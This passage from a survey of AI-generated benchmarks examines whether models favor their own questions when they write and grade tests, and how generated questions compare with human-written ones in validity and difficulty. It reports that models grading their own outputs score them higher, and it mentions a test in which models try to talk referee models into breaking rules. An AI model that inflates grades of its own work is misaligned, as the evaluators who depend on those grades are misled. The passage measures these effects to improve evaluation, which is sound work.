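|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank that the other models give it, so a negative number means the model favors itself. Gemini's bias is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457)/2, or −0.261.

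They also measured the two roles separately. To isolate the effect of writing the test, they scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a translation metric unrelated to the three models. To isolate the effect of grading, they used source texts written by people.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades the answers | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
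| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Every model favored itself more when it both wrote and graded the test than when it only wrote it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but only Claude showed more bias doing both than doing either alone. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, doing both produced less bias than grading alone. The comparisons with grading alone are rough because the grading test used different texts.

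The researchers trace the writing bias partly to repetitive texts. They measure diversity with chrF, which scores how many short character sequences two texts share. For each text, they average its five highest chrF scores against the same model's other texts, then average the results over all the texts. A high result means that the model keeps writing similar texts. In Bemba and Aymara, each of the three models wrote texts that resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. Some of these texts also repeated themselves in a loop, including 22% of Gemini's.

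A benchmark builder can use the measure to keep only the most varied texts. Using the 50 most varied of the 200 texts instead of a random 50 reduced the writing bias from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, while Claude's went from −0.053 to +0.045. When the models also graded, Gemini's bias still fell, from −0.342 to −0.250, but GPT-4.1's and Claude's hardly changed, so more varied questions apparently do little to reduce bias in grading.

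The bias was also much smaller in English, which all three models write well. It stayed within about 0.15 of zero when the source texts were in English.

### Studies that find little or no self-bias

Other text-only studies have found much smaller effects. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), four model families wrote tests on spotting anomalies in text, and none got the top score on its own test. *DevBench* (2026) compared programming tasks from three generators, with 684 candidates each, and found no systematic advantage for models from the same family as the generator. *SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether models notice discrepancies between a paper and its code. Switching between reference descriptions written by GPT and by Gemini changed the scores of 22 models by 0.2 points on average and 3.7 at most.

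Large differences between models can cancel out to an average near zero, though. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, reports an average own-family advantage of 0.5 points. But GPT-5.4-mini did 28.2 points better on its own family's tasks and GLM-5.1 did 25.5 points better, while MiniMax-M3 did 19.0 points worse and Claude Haiku 4.5 did 18.5 points worse. In Zheng and colleagues' family comparison in BenchBench, the Claude family also did worse on its own questions.

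The few tests with images have found no clear self-bias either:

- Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, used Qwen, GPT and Gemini models to help build 30,000 questions about pictures of people, places and things. In a small check, the one model they examined did not do significantly better on its own questions. They give no figures.
- *ProMQA-Assembly* (2025) tested questions about assembling objects. GPT-4o did best on its own questions, but it also did best on everyone else's. Each generator supplied only 20 valid questions.
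- Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro write the wrong options for image questions. The rankings of 18 vision-language models were very similar whichever model wrote them.
- Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *MultivationBench*, tested whether models understand characters' motives in picture stories. Families that had helped write the questions scored 5.9 points higher overall.

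Chung and colleagues tested whether self-bias caused that 5.9-point lead. Half of their questions use standard definitions from psychology as options, and the other half use options that models wrote. If self-bias caused the lead, the model families that wrote the options should lead by more on the second half. Their lead there was only 0.8 points larger, with an interval from −0.4 to 2.0, and it was 2.0 points smaller on a measure that gives partial credit. Those families probably led because they were stronger.

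### Why the results differ

The source of the answer keys probably explains much of the disagreement. Silencer's generators wrote their own keys, and many were wrong. In Chung and colleagues' benchmark, human annotators chose the keys. Experts who checked 900 of Ma and colleagues' questions agreed with the key on 98.7%. If the other 1.3% of keys are wrong, the formula gives an advantage of 0.65 points under the same assumptions as before, which a small check could not detect.

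Free-text grading is another likely reason, and differences in difficulty can also look like a family advantage. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark on turning research papers into policy briefs, GPT-4o scored 10–12 points lower when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the prompts than when OpenAI's o3 did. DeepSeek-V3's score dropped just as much, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1's prompts were harder rather than biased toward its own family.

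*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tests models as referees of a role-playing game while other models try to talk them into breaking the rules. GPT models failed against 3.5% of attempts by GPT models and 19.3% of attempts by models from other families. But the GPT models' attempts were also the least successful against every other family. After correcting for this, GPT models failed against their own family 1.11 times as often as expected.

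Several of the studies are also too small to settle the matter. With 20 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 11 points, so *ProMQA-Assembly* could easily miss an advantage of the size that Silencer found. A model that scores about 70% needs roughly 1,300 of its own questions and 1,300 of other models' for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. (This treats the questions as independent. Using other models' results to correct for difficulty can reduce the number.)

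### What should carry over to image-based multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests should avoid grading bias, but it can occur when models describe an image in their own words. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) describes a caption in which DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun. Most graders scored the caption below their average, but DeepSeek-VL2 scored it 0.121 above its own average.

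Wrong answer keys should still matter, especially when the generator reads the answer off the figure. A model that wrongly marks B as the more potent compound in the dose-response plot will probably choose B again when it takes the test. None of the image studies above isolates this effect. A direct test would have several models write keys for the same human-written figure questions, then score every model against each set of keys.

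Silencer's rewording step can't correct a misread figure, because it changes only the text. Xu and colleagues' diversity measure looks only at text too. Its benefit came in languages the models write poorly, so it would probably do little for science questions in English. No one has tested whether generators favor the kinds of figures they read well.

### A benchmark whose authors name the risk

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) is a text-only benchmark of 6,211 questions about 494 scientific papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote every question and expected answer. The team spot-checked some during development, but no experts validated a sample. A Gemini model also graded all the answers, including those from Gemini models. Imran and Solanky warn that models from the same family may have a small advantage, and propose using several generators and graders from different families.

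Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the questions, ranked first of eight models in a trial on 100 questions, with a perfect 5.000 for factual accuracy. It ranked fifth on the share of quotations that actually appear in the paper, which a program checks without relying on Gemini's judgment. The two Gemini models ranked first and second on the share of required sections cited, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had chosen those sections when it wrote the questions.

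Either self-bias or thorough reading would produce this pattern. Gemini 3 Flash also came last on citation precision, which relies on passages that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require more than one generator.

### Reducing and reporting self-bias

The best protection against self-bias is to take the answer key from data, a paper or an expert, because wrong keys were the largest source of this bias in Silencer. In *SOMA* (2026), a video benchmark, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash fills in fixed question templates, and rules derive the key and the distractors from existing annotations.

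Benchmark builders should also use several models to generate questions. In *AutoBench-V*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2024) choose a model at random to write each question, then choose at random again for the model that writes its answer options. This reduces each model's advantage and lets builders measure it.

A model from a different family should check the items. In *RefusalBench* (2025), some models approved their own items more often than other models did, by up to 25.8 points. Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter with its own items, approving 75.7% of them in one set, while other models approved 97.3%. Another model from the same family is a poor substitute. In *CSWBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded creative writing and favored work by related GPT models about as much as its own.

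Attempts to remove self-bias can also overcorrect. *SOMA* includes its generator among the models that take the blind test, and drops questions that the generator and at least one other model answer correctly. This removes some questions that are easy for the generator, but it may put the generator at a disadvantage, much as RefineBot tended to lower the scores of models in its loop more than the scores of other models.

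In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the 2,100 questions and took the test. One of the study's safeguards against this is giving every model the same questions. That makes the comparison consistent, but it is not enough, because the questions could still suit Gemini better. The study does caution readers about small gaps at the top of its ranking.

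A report should therefore give every model's score on each generator's questions, with the number of questions. Readers can then see whether a model does unusually well on questions from its own family, compared with the other models tested. If one model wrote all of a benchmark's questions, a second model can rewrite a sample. *EpiQAL* (2026), a text-only benchmark on epidemiology, did this for 50 articles in each of its three parts. Among models from neither generator's family, the rank correlations between scores on the old and new questions were 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00. These correlations measure how much the choice of generator affects other models' rankings, but not whether either generator has an advantage.

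If one model generated all the questions, the safest choice is to leave its whole family out of the main ranking or list those models separately. If several models generated them, every model can stay in the ranking but be scored only on questions from other families. When *DynamicMCPBench* recalculated its ranking this way, GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3% to 46.4%, level with the model in third place. Because the models are then scored on somewhat different questions, the ranking should also correct for how difficult each generator's questions were for models from other families.

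## How generated questions compare with questions people write

The usual alternative to a generated benchmark is one written by people, who also make mistakes. A generator's error rate therefore needs to be compared with the human error rate, not with zero. Validity and difficulty need to be compared separately.

### How often experts get their own questions wrong

The errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts, are unusually well documented. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, and several models answered each question repeatedly to show where their answers conflicted with the key. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not resolve the other 689.

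One question with a wrong answer key is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The task is to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both. The original key was "less than 1", because different hardware operations round numbers slightly differently, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

The 1,143 revised questions, 46% of the total, include some in which only the explanation was wrong, which has no effect on scores. The share with wrong keys is therefore below 46%. The models' scores give an estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. On the text-only questions, correcting the benchmark raised GPT-5.2's overall score by 9.95 percentage points and its score on the changed questions by 38.04 points. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up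 9.95/38.04 of the benchmark, or about 26%. The results for four of the other six models in the same table also give 26%, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%.

That very high rate exaggerates how often experts make mistakes, because the exam kept only questions that leading models had failed, which made wrong answer keys more common. The auditors also used models' answers as evidence, so they may have changed some keys to match those answers without good reason. But some of the 689 unsettled questions are probably wrong too.

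Correcting the exam raised all seven models' scores by 8 to 12 points, but their ranking did not change. A benchmark with many faulty questions can apparently still rank models correctly when the differences between them are large.

Ordinary exams seem to have fewer errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, 24 of them with images. The researchers reread every question that no more than one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answer keys (2.7% of the 73 questions, with an interval of 1% to 9%), both in a high-school exam. The true rate could be higher, because this method misses any wrong key that matches the answers of two or more models.

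Other audits also show that errors in human-written questions are common, though the two described here give no comparable rate. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) relabeled part of MMLU by hand and found a "non-negligible" proportion of errors. Correcting the questions automatically was hard, even after people had labeled the type of each error. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop in which contributors had to write out a full solution to each of their own questions. Writing the solutions exposed a mistake in the question or answer in several cases, and later discussion with the other contributors led to further corrections, some of them major.

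In GSM8K, 5% of the questions are invalid, and in ListQA, 1.7% are. A few percent therefore looks normal for a human-written test, though the rate can be much higher when the questions are extremely hard. The pilot audits found 3–7% of questions faulty in carefully filtered generated sets, which is roughly normal. The rate in ArXivQA is 37%, far above that range.

### Two reading tests remade by a model

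The most direct comparison is by Gill and colleagues, who had GPT-4 Turbo remake two text-only reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. Crowdworkers rather than subject experts wrote the original questions, which are about passages from Wikipedia. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies, and DROP requires reasoning about quantities, such as counting or subtracting.

CondaQA also tests consistency by asking the same question about four versions of a passage. One passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterward. In one edited version, the guitar also burned, so the answer changes. A second edit rewords the passage's negation, and a third removes it. A model passes only if it answers correctly for all four versions, which is hard to do by relying on a clue in the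 question.

Gill and colleagues first used the instructions given to the crowdworkers as prompts, but these worked poorly. They then divided the work into steps. For CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo had to identify what the passage negates, remove the negation, consider what follows from it, and then write a question. The first prompts of this kind produced valid questions 37.5% of the time for CondaQA and 25% for DROP, in samples of 16.

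The largest improvements came from generating eight questions per passage and keeping the first that passed a series of checks, each done by another model call. For DROP, listing nine kinds of numerical reasoning and asking for a question of each kind also helped. A similar list for CondaQA made the questions much worse.

One of the authors checked questions generated with the final prompts and judged 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of about 100 DROP questions valid. In the DROP prompt's last small trial, all 16 questions had been judged valid. A perfect result on 16 questions is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%, so a larger sample was needed.

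### What reviewers preferred

Gill and colleagues then asked 16 researchers in language processing to compare generated questions with human-written ones. The researchers saw the specification for each dataset and chose the question that met it better, without knowing which one was generated.

The abstract of the result, that reviewers often preferred the generated version, makes the difference sound larger than it was. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

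| | Preferred the generated question | Preferred the human question | Tie | Generated questions judged valid | Human questions judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA (31 pairs) | 11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| DROP (32 pairs) | 8 | 6 | 18 | 26 | 25 |

These results are nearly even. The preference for generated questions was much stronger, at 53% against 20% for CondaQA, when Gill and colleagues counted only pairs where both the reviewer and an author considered the generated question valid. But this removes invalid generated questions and keeps invalid human ones, so the comparison is unfair.

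The reviewers also rejected 13 of the 31 human-written CondaQA questions. Gill and colleagues consider such questions generally valid, and think crowdworkers interpreted the instructions more freely and added some flair. GPT-4 Turbo wrote simpler text that followed the instructions more literally, which helps when reviewers judge by those instructions.

People still did better on one difficult task, adding a reasoning step to an existing DROP question. Reviewers preferred the human edit 11 times and the generated edit six times.

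### Whether the generated versions were easier

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues used only generated questions that one of them had judged valid. Three crowdworkers answered each question, and the team kept those on which at least two agreed. The team then ran five models on both versions of each test. In the table, "bundle" is the share of CondaQA questions that a model answered correctly for all four passages. The DROP score is F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference answer.

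| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | Bundle, human | Bundle, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

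Most scores were higher on the generated version. The main exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which did about equally well on single CondaQA questions but much worse on the generated bundles.

Models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written sample, but that sample was unusually hard. It consisted of questions that other researchers had earlier chosen to edit. When Gill and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, it scored 83.1, compared with 61.7 on the small sample and 84.8 on the generated questions. On a larger set of human-written DROP questions, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 70.9. Compared with these larger sets, the generated questions are only 2 to 7 points easier. This comparison is also imperfect, because the larger sets use different passages, but it is probably more accurate.

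On CondaQA, where the sample of human-written questions was typical of the full test, the generated questions were 6.8 points easier on average. A modest difference in difficulty therefore seems likely on both tests. Some of it could be due to chance, because all five models were tested on the same small sets of 59 generated questions for CondaQA and 66 for DROP.

The difference may not be due only to whether a person or a model wrote the questions. DROP's crowdworkers had to write questions that an early reading model, BiDAF, could not answer, and Gill and colleagues deliberately left out this requirement. They also note that dividing the task into simple steps may have made the questions easier as well as more valid. The CondaQA questions that people wrote were longer, averaging 27 words compared with 18 for the generated ones.

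The models ranked in the same order on both versions of DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first, and six of the ten pairs of models switched order, for a Kendall's tau of −0.2. On the bundles, Llama-3.3-70B fell from first to last. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. That caution is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak, because the best and worst models on the generated CondaQA questions were only about five questions apart.

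The comparison also covers only two tests and one generator from 2024. A newer model might write harder questions. Gill and colleagues doubt that better prompting alone would make it easy to get harder questions, because people would have to check and answer the new questions after each attempt. The human answers for this comparison cost $1,744.

### Science questions that experts accepted

*EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result for AI4S, a set of multiple-choice questions that Argonne National Laboratory in the United States is building from scientific papers, partly with language models. Llama 3 70B correctly answered 26% of the accepted AI4S questions, compared with 49% of the questions in GPQA, which experts wrote.

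AI4S has five options per question and GPQA has four, so guessing yields 20% on one and 25% on the other. A simple correction removes the effect of guessing:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The correction gives 7.5% for AI4S and 32% for GPQA, so the extra option explains very little of the gap. The scoring method matters more. Cappello and colleagues also list a normalized accuracy of 37% for the same model on AI4S, which the correction lowers to 21%.

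A more serious problem is that experts wrote 720 of the 980 candidate questions, and models generated only 260. Reviewers had assessed 317 of the candidates and accepted 254. Cappello and colleagues give no separate accuracy for the generated questions, so the 26% can't be attributed to the generator.

The experts could also test their questions on smaller models such as Llama 3 before submitting them, to check that they were hard enough. This tends to select questions that Llama models get wrong, whether because the questions are hard or because they are flawed. Llama 3 8B scored 20% on the accepted set, the score expected from guessing.

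Two fully generated sets from the same project were much easier. GPT-4 wrote 752 climate questions, also with five options, from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. GPT-4o answered 87% of them correctly, and a model listed as "Llama 3.8B", presumably Llama 3 8B, answered 78%. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 4,425 astronomy questions from review articles, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85% on them. The subjects differ, and experts did not select these questions in the same way, but the fall from 78% on the climate questions to 20% on AI4S suggests that much of AI4S's difficulty came from its human authors and reviewers.

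The evidence on quality is also weak. Mistral Large 2 rated both benchmarks from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, and AI4S averaged 4.55 against GPQA's 4.45. That lead comes entirely from the mathematics criterion, on which AI4S scored 4.81 and GPQA 3.50. Without that criterion, GPQA leads by 4.62 to 4.52. Cappello and colleagues also say the generated questions were on a par with the human ones after manual review, but they give no figures. On the 144 questions with more than one review, reviewers agreed about what to accept only 61% of the time.

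AI4S shows that combining human writing, model generation and expert review can produce questions that are hard for Llama 3, but it doesn't establish that generated questions are as good as GPQA's or harder than them.

### Students' answers

Students provide an independent check, because they did not write the questions and do not share a model's training. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, covering 91 US college classes and 1,686 students.

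OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a ten-question exam for each of 71 classes, using the syllabus and earlier homework or exams. It wrote and judged the questions one at a time, seeing some of its accepted and rejected questions before writing the next. Once it had 20 acceptable questions, another round of judging removed any with a doubtful answer key and kept the ten hardest. For the other 20 classes, all in statistics, the exams used questions that people had written for a practice version of the Advanced Placement exam, a standardized test for high-school students.

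Students answered about 60% of the generated questions correctly and 39% of the human-written ones. Isley and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination with the test model that Takayama and Shimizu use, but without the constant 1.702. On this scale, the average student has an ability of 0, and higher difficulty values mean harder questions. Mean difficulty was −0.45 for generated questions and 0.35 for human-written ones. Mean discrimination was 1.3 for generated questions and 1.2 for human-written ones, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

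Generated and human-written questions have similar discrimination, but which kind is more useful depends on the test-taker's ability. The information a question gives about someone's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is that person's chance of answering correctly. For an average student, a typical generated question gives 0.39 and a typical human-written one gives 0.34. For a student two standard deviations above average, the values are 0.06 and 0.15, because the generated question is easier and such a student will almost certainly get it right. Generated questions like these would suit most students but would be poor at separating leading models.

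The study was not randomized, which limits what it can show about the effect of who wrote the questions. The generated exams covered many subjects, while the human questions covered only statistics. All students took the same quantitative reasoning test at the start of the semester. This puts their abilities on one scale but doesn't separate the effect of the writer from that of the subject. The generator's prompt also included, as good examples, five questions from the same Advanced Placement practice exam. Isley and colleagues left out human questions with figures or tables.

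*LLMs in the Classroom* (Witsken, Crk and Gultepe, 2025) did assign questions at random, though with only 25 students. The instructor of an operating-systems course wrote 32 questions, and ChatGPT wrote a counterpart on the same topic for 24 of them. Each student received one question from each pair. This time the generated questions were harder. Students scored an average of 73.9% on them and 82.7% on the instructor's questions.

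The instructor worked through every generated question and rejected any that were ambiguous or took a different amount of effort than the matching human-written question. One rejected question, about how many disk operations it takes to find a file, omitted assumptions needed to determine the answer. After a rejection, the instructor repeated the prompt in a new conversation until it produced an acceptable question, but five human-written questions never got an acceptable counterpart, and three more had none for lack of time.

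The average for human questions seems to include the eight questions without a generated counterpart. Random assignment within pairs should produce roughly equal numbers of answers, but students gave 459 answers to human questions and 255 to generated ones, so about 200 of the human answers probably come from those eight. If students averaged 94% on them, there would be no difference on the matched pairs. That is possible, but the eight questions would have to be very easy.

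Witsken and colleagues suggest that the generated questions may have been harder or that the students may have been used to the instructor's style. The second explanation would not apply to a benchmark for models. The students could not tell the generated questions from the human-written ones. On average, they put the chance that a person wrote a question at 62% for human-written questions and 60% for generated ones.

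### Portuguese schoolchildren

*From Model to Classroom* (Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, 2025), a study of reading questions for Portuguese elementary schools, separates validity from difficulty most clearly. It compared 45 questions from an educational publisher with 45 from each of three generators. Two of the generators, GPT-4o and Google's open model Gemma-2, wrote complete questions in one step. The third used a small model to write the stem and Gemma-2 to add the options.

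Eighteen teachers and publishing staff reviewed the questions, three per question, without knowing where they came from. By majority vote, they accepted 33 of the 45 human-written questions and 33 each from GPT-4o and Gemma-2, but only 25 from the two-step generator. In the two-step version, the options often did not fit the question because different models had written them.

The identical totals are partly a coincidence. With 45 questions, 33 acceptances are consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 59% to 84%, so a real difference of ten points could easily go unnoticed. The faults also differed. Reviewers found unclear options in six of Gemma-2's questions and two of the human ones, and problems with the answer in two of Gemma-2's and seven of the human ones. In most of those seven, the passage contained an answer but none of the options matched it.

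The 284 children answered only the accepted questions. Questions from all four sources were similarly difficult, with average error rates between 20% and 23%. Leite and colleagues measured discrimination by subtracting the share of correct answers among the weakest 27% of students from the share among the strongest 27%. The human questions averaged 0.41, and the two-step generator's questions had the lowest average, 0.34. The human questions did slightly better on both measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

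The children were also more likely to choose distractors that people had written. Each of the three distractors was chosen by at least one child in 58% of human-written questions, compared with 52% for Gemma-2, 45% for GPT-4o and 36% for the two-step generator. A distractor that nobody chooses doesn't make a question harder. GPT-4o's difficulty labels were more informative here than in the data-science class, since children made more mistakes on the questions it had rated harder.

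In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025), students took a 17-question exam that GPT-4o had written for a course on language processing. The researchers conclude that such questions can match human ones, but they compared the results only with typical values for other tests, not directly with results for human-written questions. The mean difficulty was −4.31 and the mean discrimination was 0.75. Under the model that Isley and colleagues used, an average student would answer a typical question correctly about 96% of the time.

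### Medical education and questions with images

Medical schools rely heavily on multiple-choice exams, so generated questions have been tested there. Witsken and colleagues summarize two 2023 studies that compared generated questions with human-written ones. Cheung and colleagues had assessors rate 50 questions by professors and 50 by ChatGPT, and found no significant difference on five aspects of quality. Olney had medical experts rate questions based on an anatomy and physiology textbook, and also found no significant difference. Neither study judged the questions by how students answered them.

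Isley and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Tan and colleagues of 60 papers on generating test questions with language models. Most of the papers did not measure the questions' difficulty or discrimination from test results. Isley and colleagues also describe two smaller studies that did. In one, with 36 students, ChatGPT's questions discriminated slightly less well than human-written ones. In the other, with 207 people answering algebra questions, they discriminated slightly better.

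All the direct comparisons described here use text questions. The closest evidence for images is the MMMU experiment, in which AutoConverter's wrong options were about as hard as human-written ones, but people had written the questions and correct answers. The text results need testing on images before they are applied there, because reviewers who look mainly at the wording may prefer a clearly worded question even if it is based on a misread figure.

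### When models judge the questions

A model can compare thousands of questions cheaply, but its preferences are poor evidence of quality. In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) generated 9,225 text problems for training models to reason. To assess their quality, they sampled 100 mathematics and 100 physics problems from each of three sources: Humanity's Last Exam, problems written by GPT-5, and problems written by Gemini 3 Pro. A model judge ranked sets of three problems, one from each source in random order, on clarity, soundness and depth of reasoning. First place earned 3 points and last place 1.

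| Judge | Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.14 | 2.67 | 2.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.30 | 2.53 | 2.18 |

An average of 1.14 means that o4-mini ranked the human-written problem last at least 86% of the time. To reduce self-preference, Zhu and colleagues chose judges that had not written any of the problems. But both judges come from the companies whose models wrote the generated problems, and models from the same company may favor similar writing. In addition, o4-mini was judging some problems it had helped select, because a GPT-5 problem entered the set only if both GPT-5 and o4-mini approved it.

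No human experts took part in the comparison, so nobody knows whether they would agree with the rankings. Humanity's Last Exam is also a questionable standard for clarity, because many of its questions needed correction. The judges may have been right that the generated problems were clearer, but that would not mean they are clearer than human-written questions in general.

The rankings also measure difficulty poorly. The judges ranked Humanity's Last Exam lowest, but Zhu and colleagues found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, solved only 7.3% of its text questions, compared with 37.5% of their own problems. Wrong answer keys lower the 7.3% figure, but if 26% of the questions were faulty and the model got all of those wrong, it would still have solved only about 10% of the sound ones.

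### Results for validity and difficulty

The four comparisons of validity show little sign of a large difference between generated and human-written questions. However, the two that used human reviewers were small, and the other two relied on model judges.

| Study | Generator | Human writers | Measure of validity or quality | Generated | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues, CondaQA | GPT-4 Turbo | Crowdworkers | Judged valid by researchers | 65% | 58% |
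| Gill and colleagues, DROP | GPT-4 Turbo | Crowdworkers | Judged valid by researchers | 81% | 78% |
| Leite and colleagues | GPT-4o; Gemma-2 | Educational publisher | Accepted by expert reviewers | 73%; 73% | 73% |
| Cappello and colleagues | Models such as GPT-4, mixed with human questions | Experts (GPQA) | Mistral Large 2's rating out of 5 | 4.55 (mixed set) | 4.45 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5; Gemini 3 Pro | Experts (Humanity's Last Exam) | o4-mini's ranking, with 3 as the best | 2.67; 2.20 | 1.14 |

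The results for difficulty vary more, and they depend heavily on which human-written questions the generated ones are compared with. A higher percentage means an easier set of questions.

| Study | Generator | Human writers | Measure of difficulty | Generated | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues, CondaQA | GPT-4 Turbo | Crowdworkers | o3-mini's accuracy | 83.1% | 72.4% |
| Gill and colleagues, DROP | GPT-4 Turbo | Crowdworkers | o3-mini's F1 score | 90.9% | 74.3% on the small sample, 84.3% on a larger set |
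| Cappello and colleagues | Models such as GPT-4, mixed with human questions | Experts (GPQA) | Llama 3 70B's accuracy | 26% (mixed set, five options) | 49% (four options) |
| Isley and colleagues | o3-mini | Exam writers | College students' accuracy | 60% (many subjects) | 39% (statistics) |
| Witsken and colleagues | ChatGPT | Course instructor | College students' average score | 73.9% | 82.7% |
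| Leite and colleagues | GPT-4o; Gemma-2; two-step generator | Educational publisher | Children's accuracy on accepted questions | 77–80% | 77% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Experts (Humanity's Last Exam) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy | 37.5% | 7.3% |
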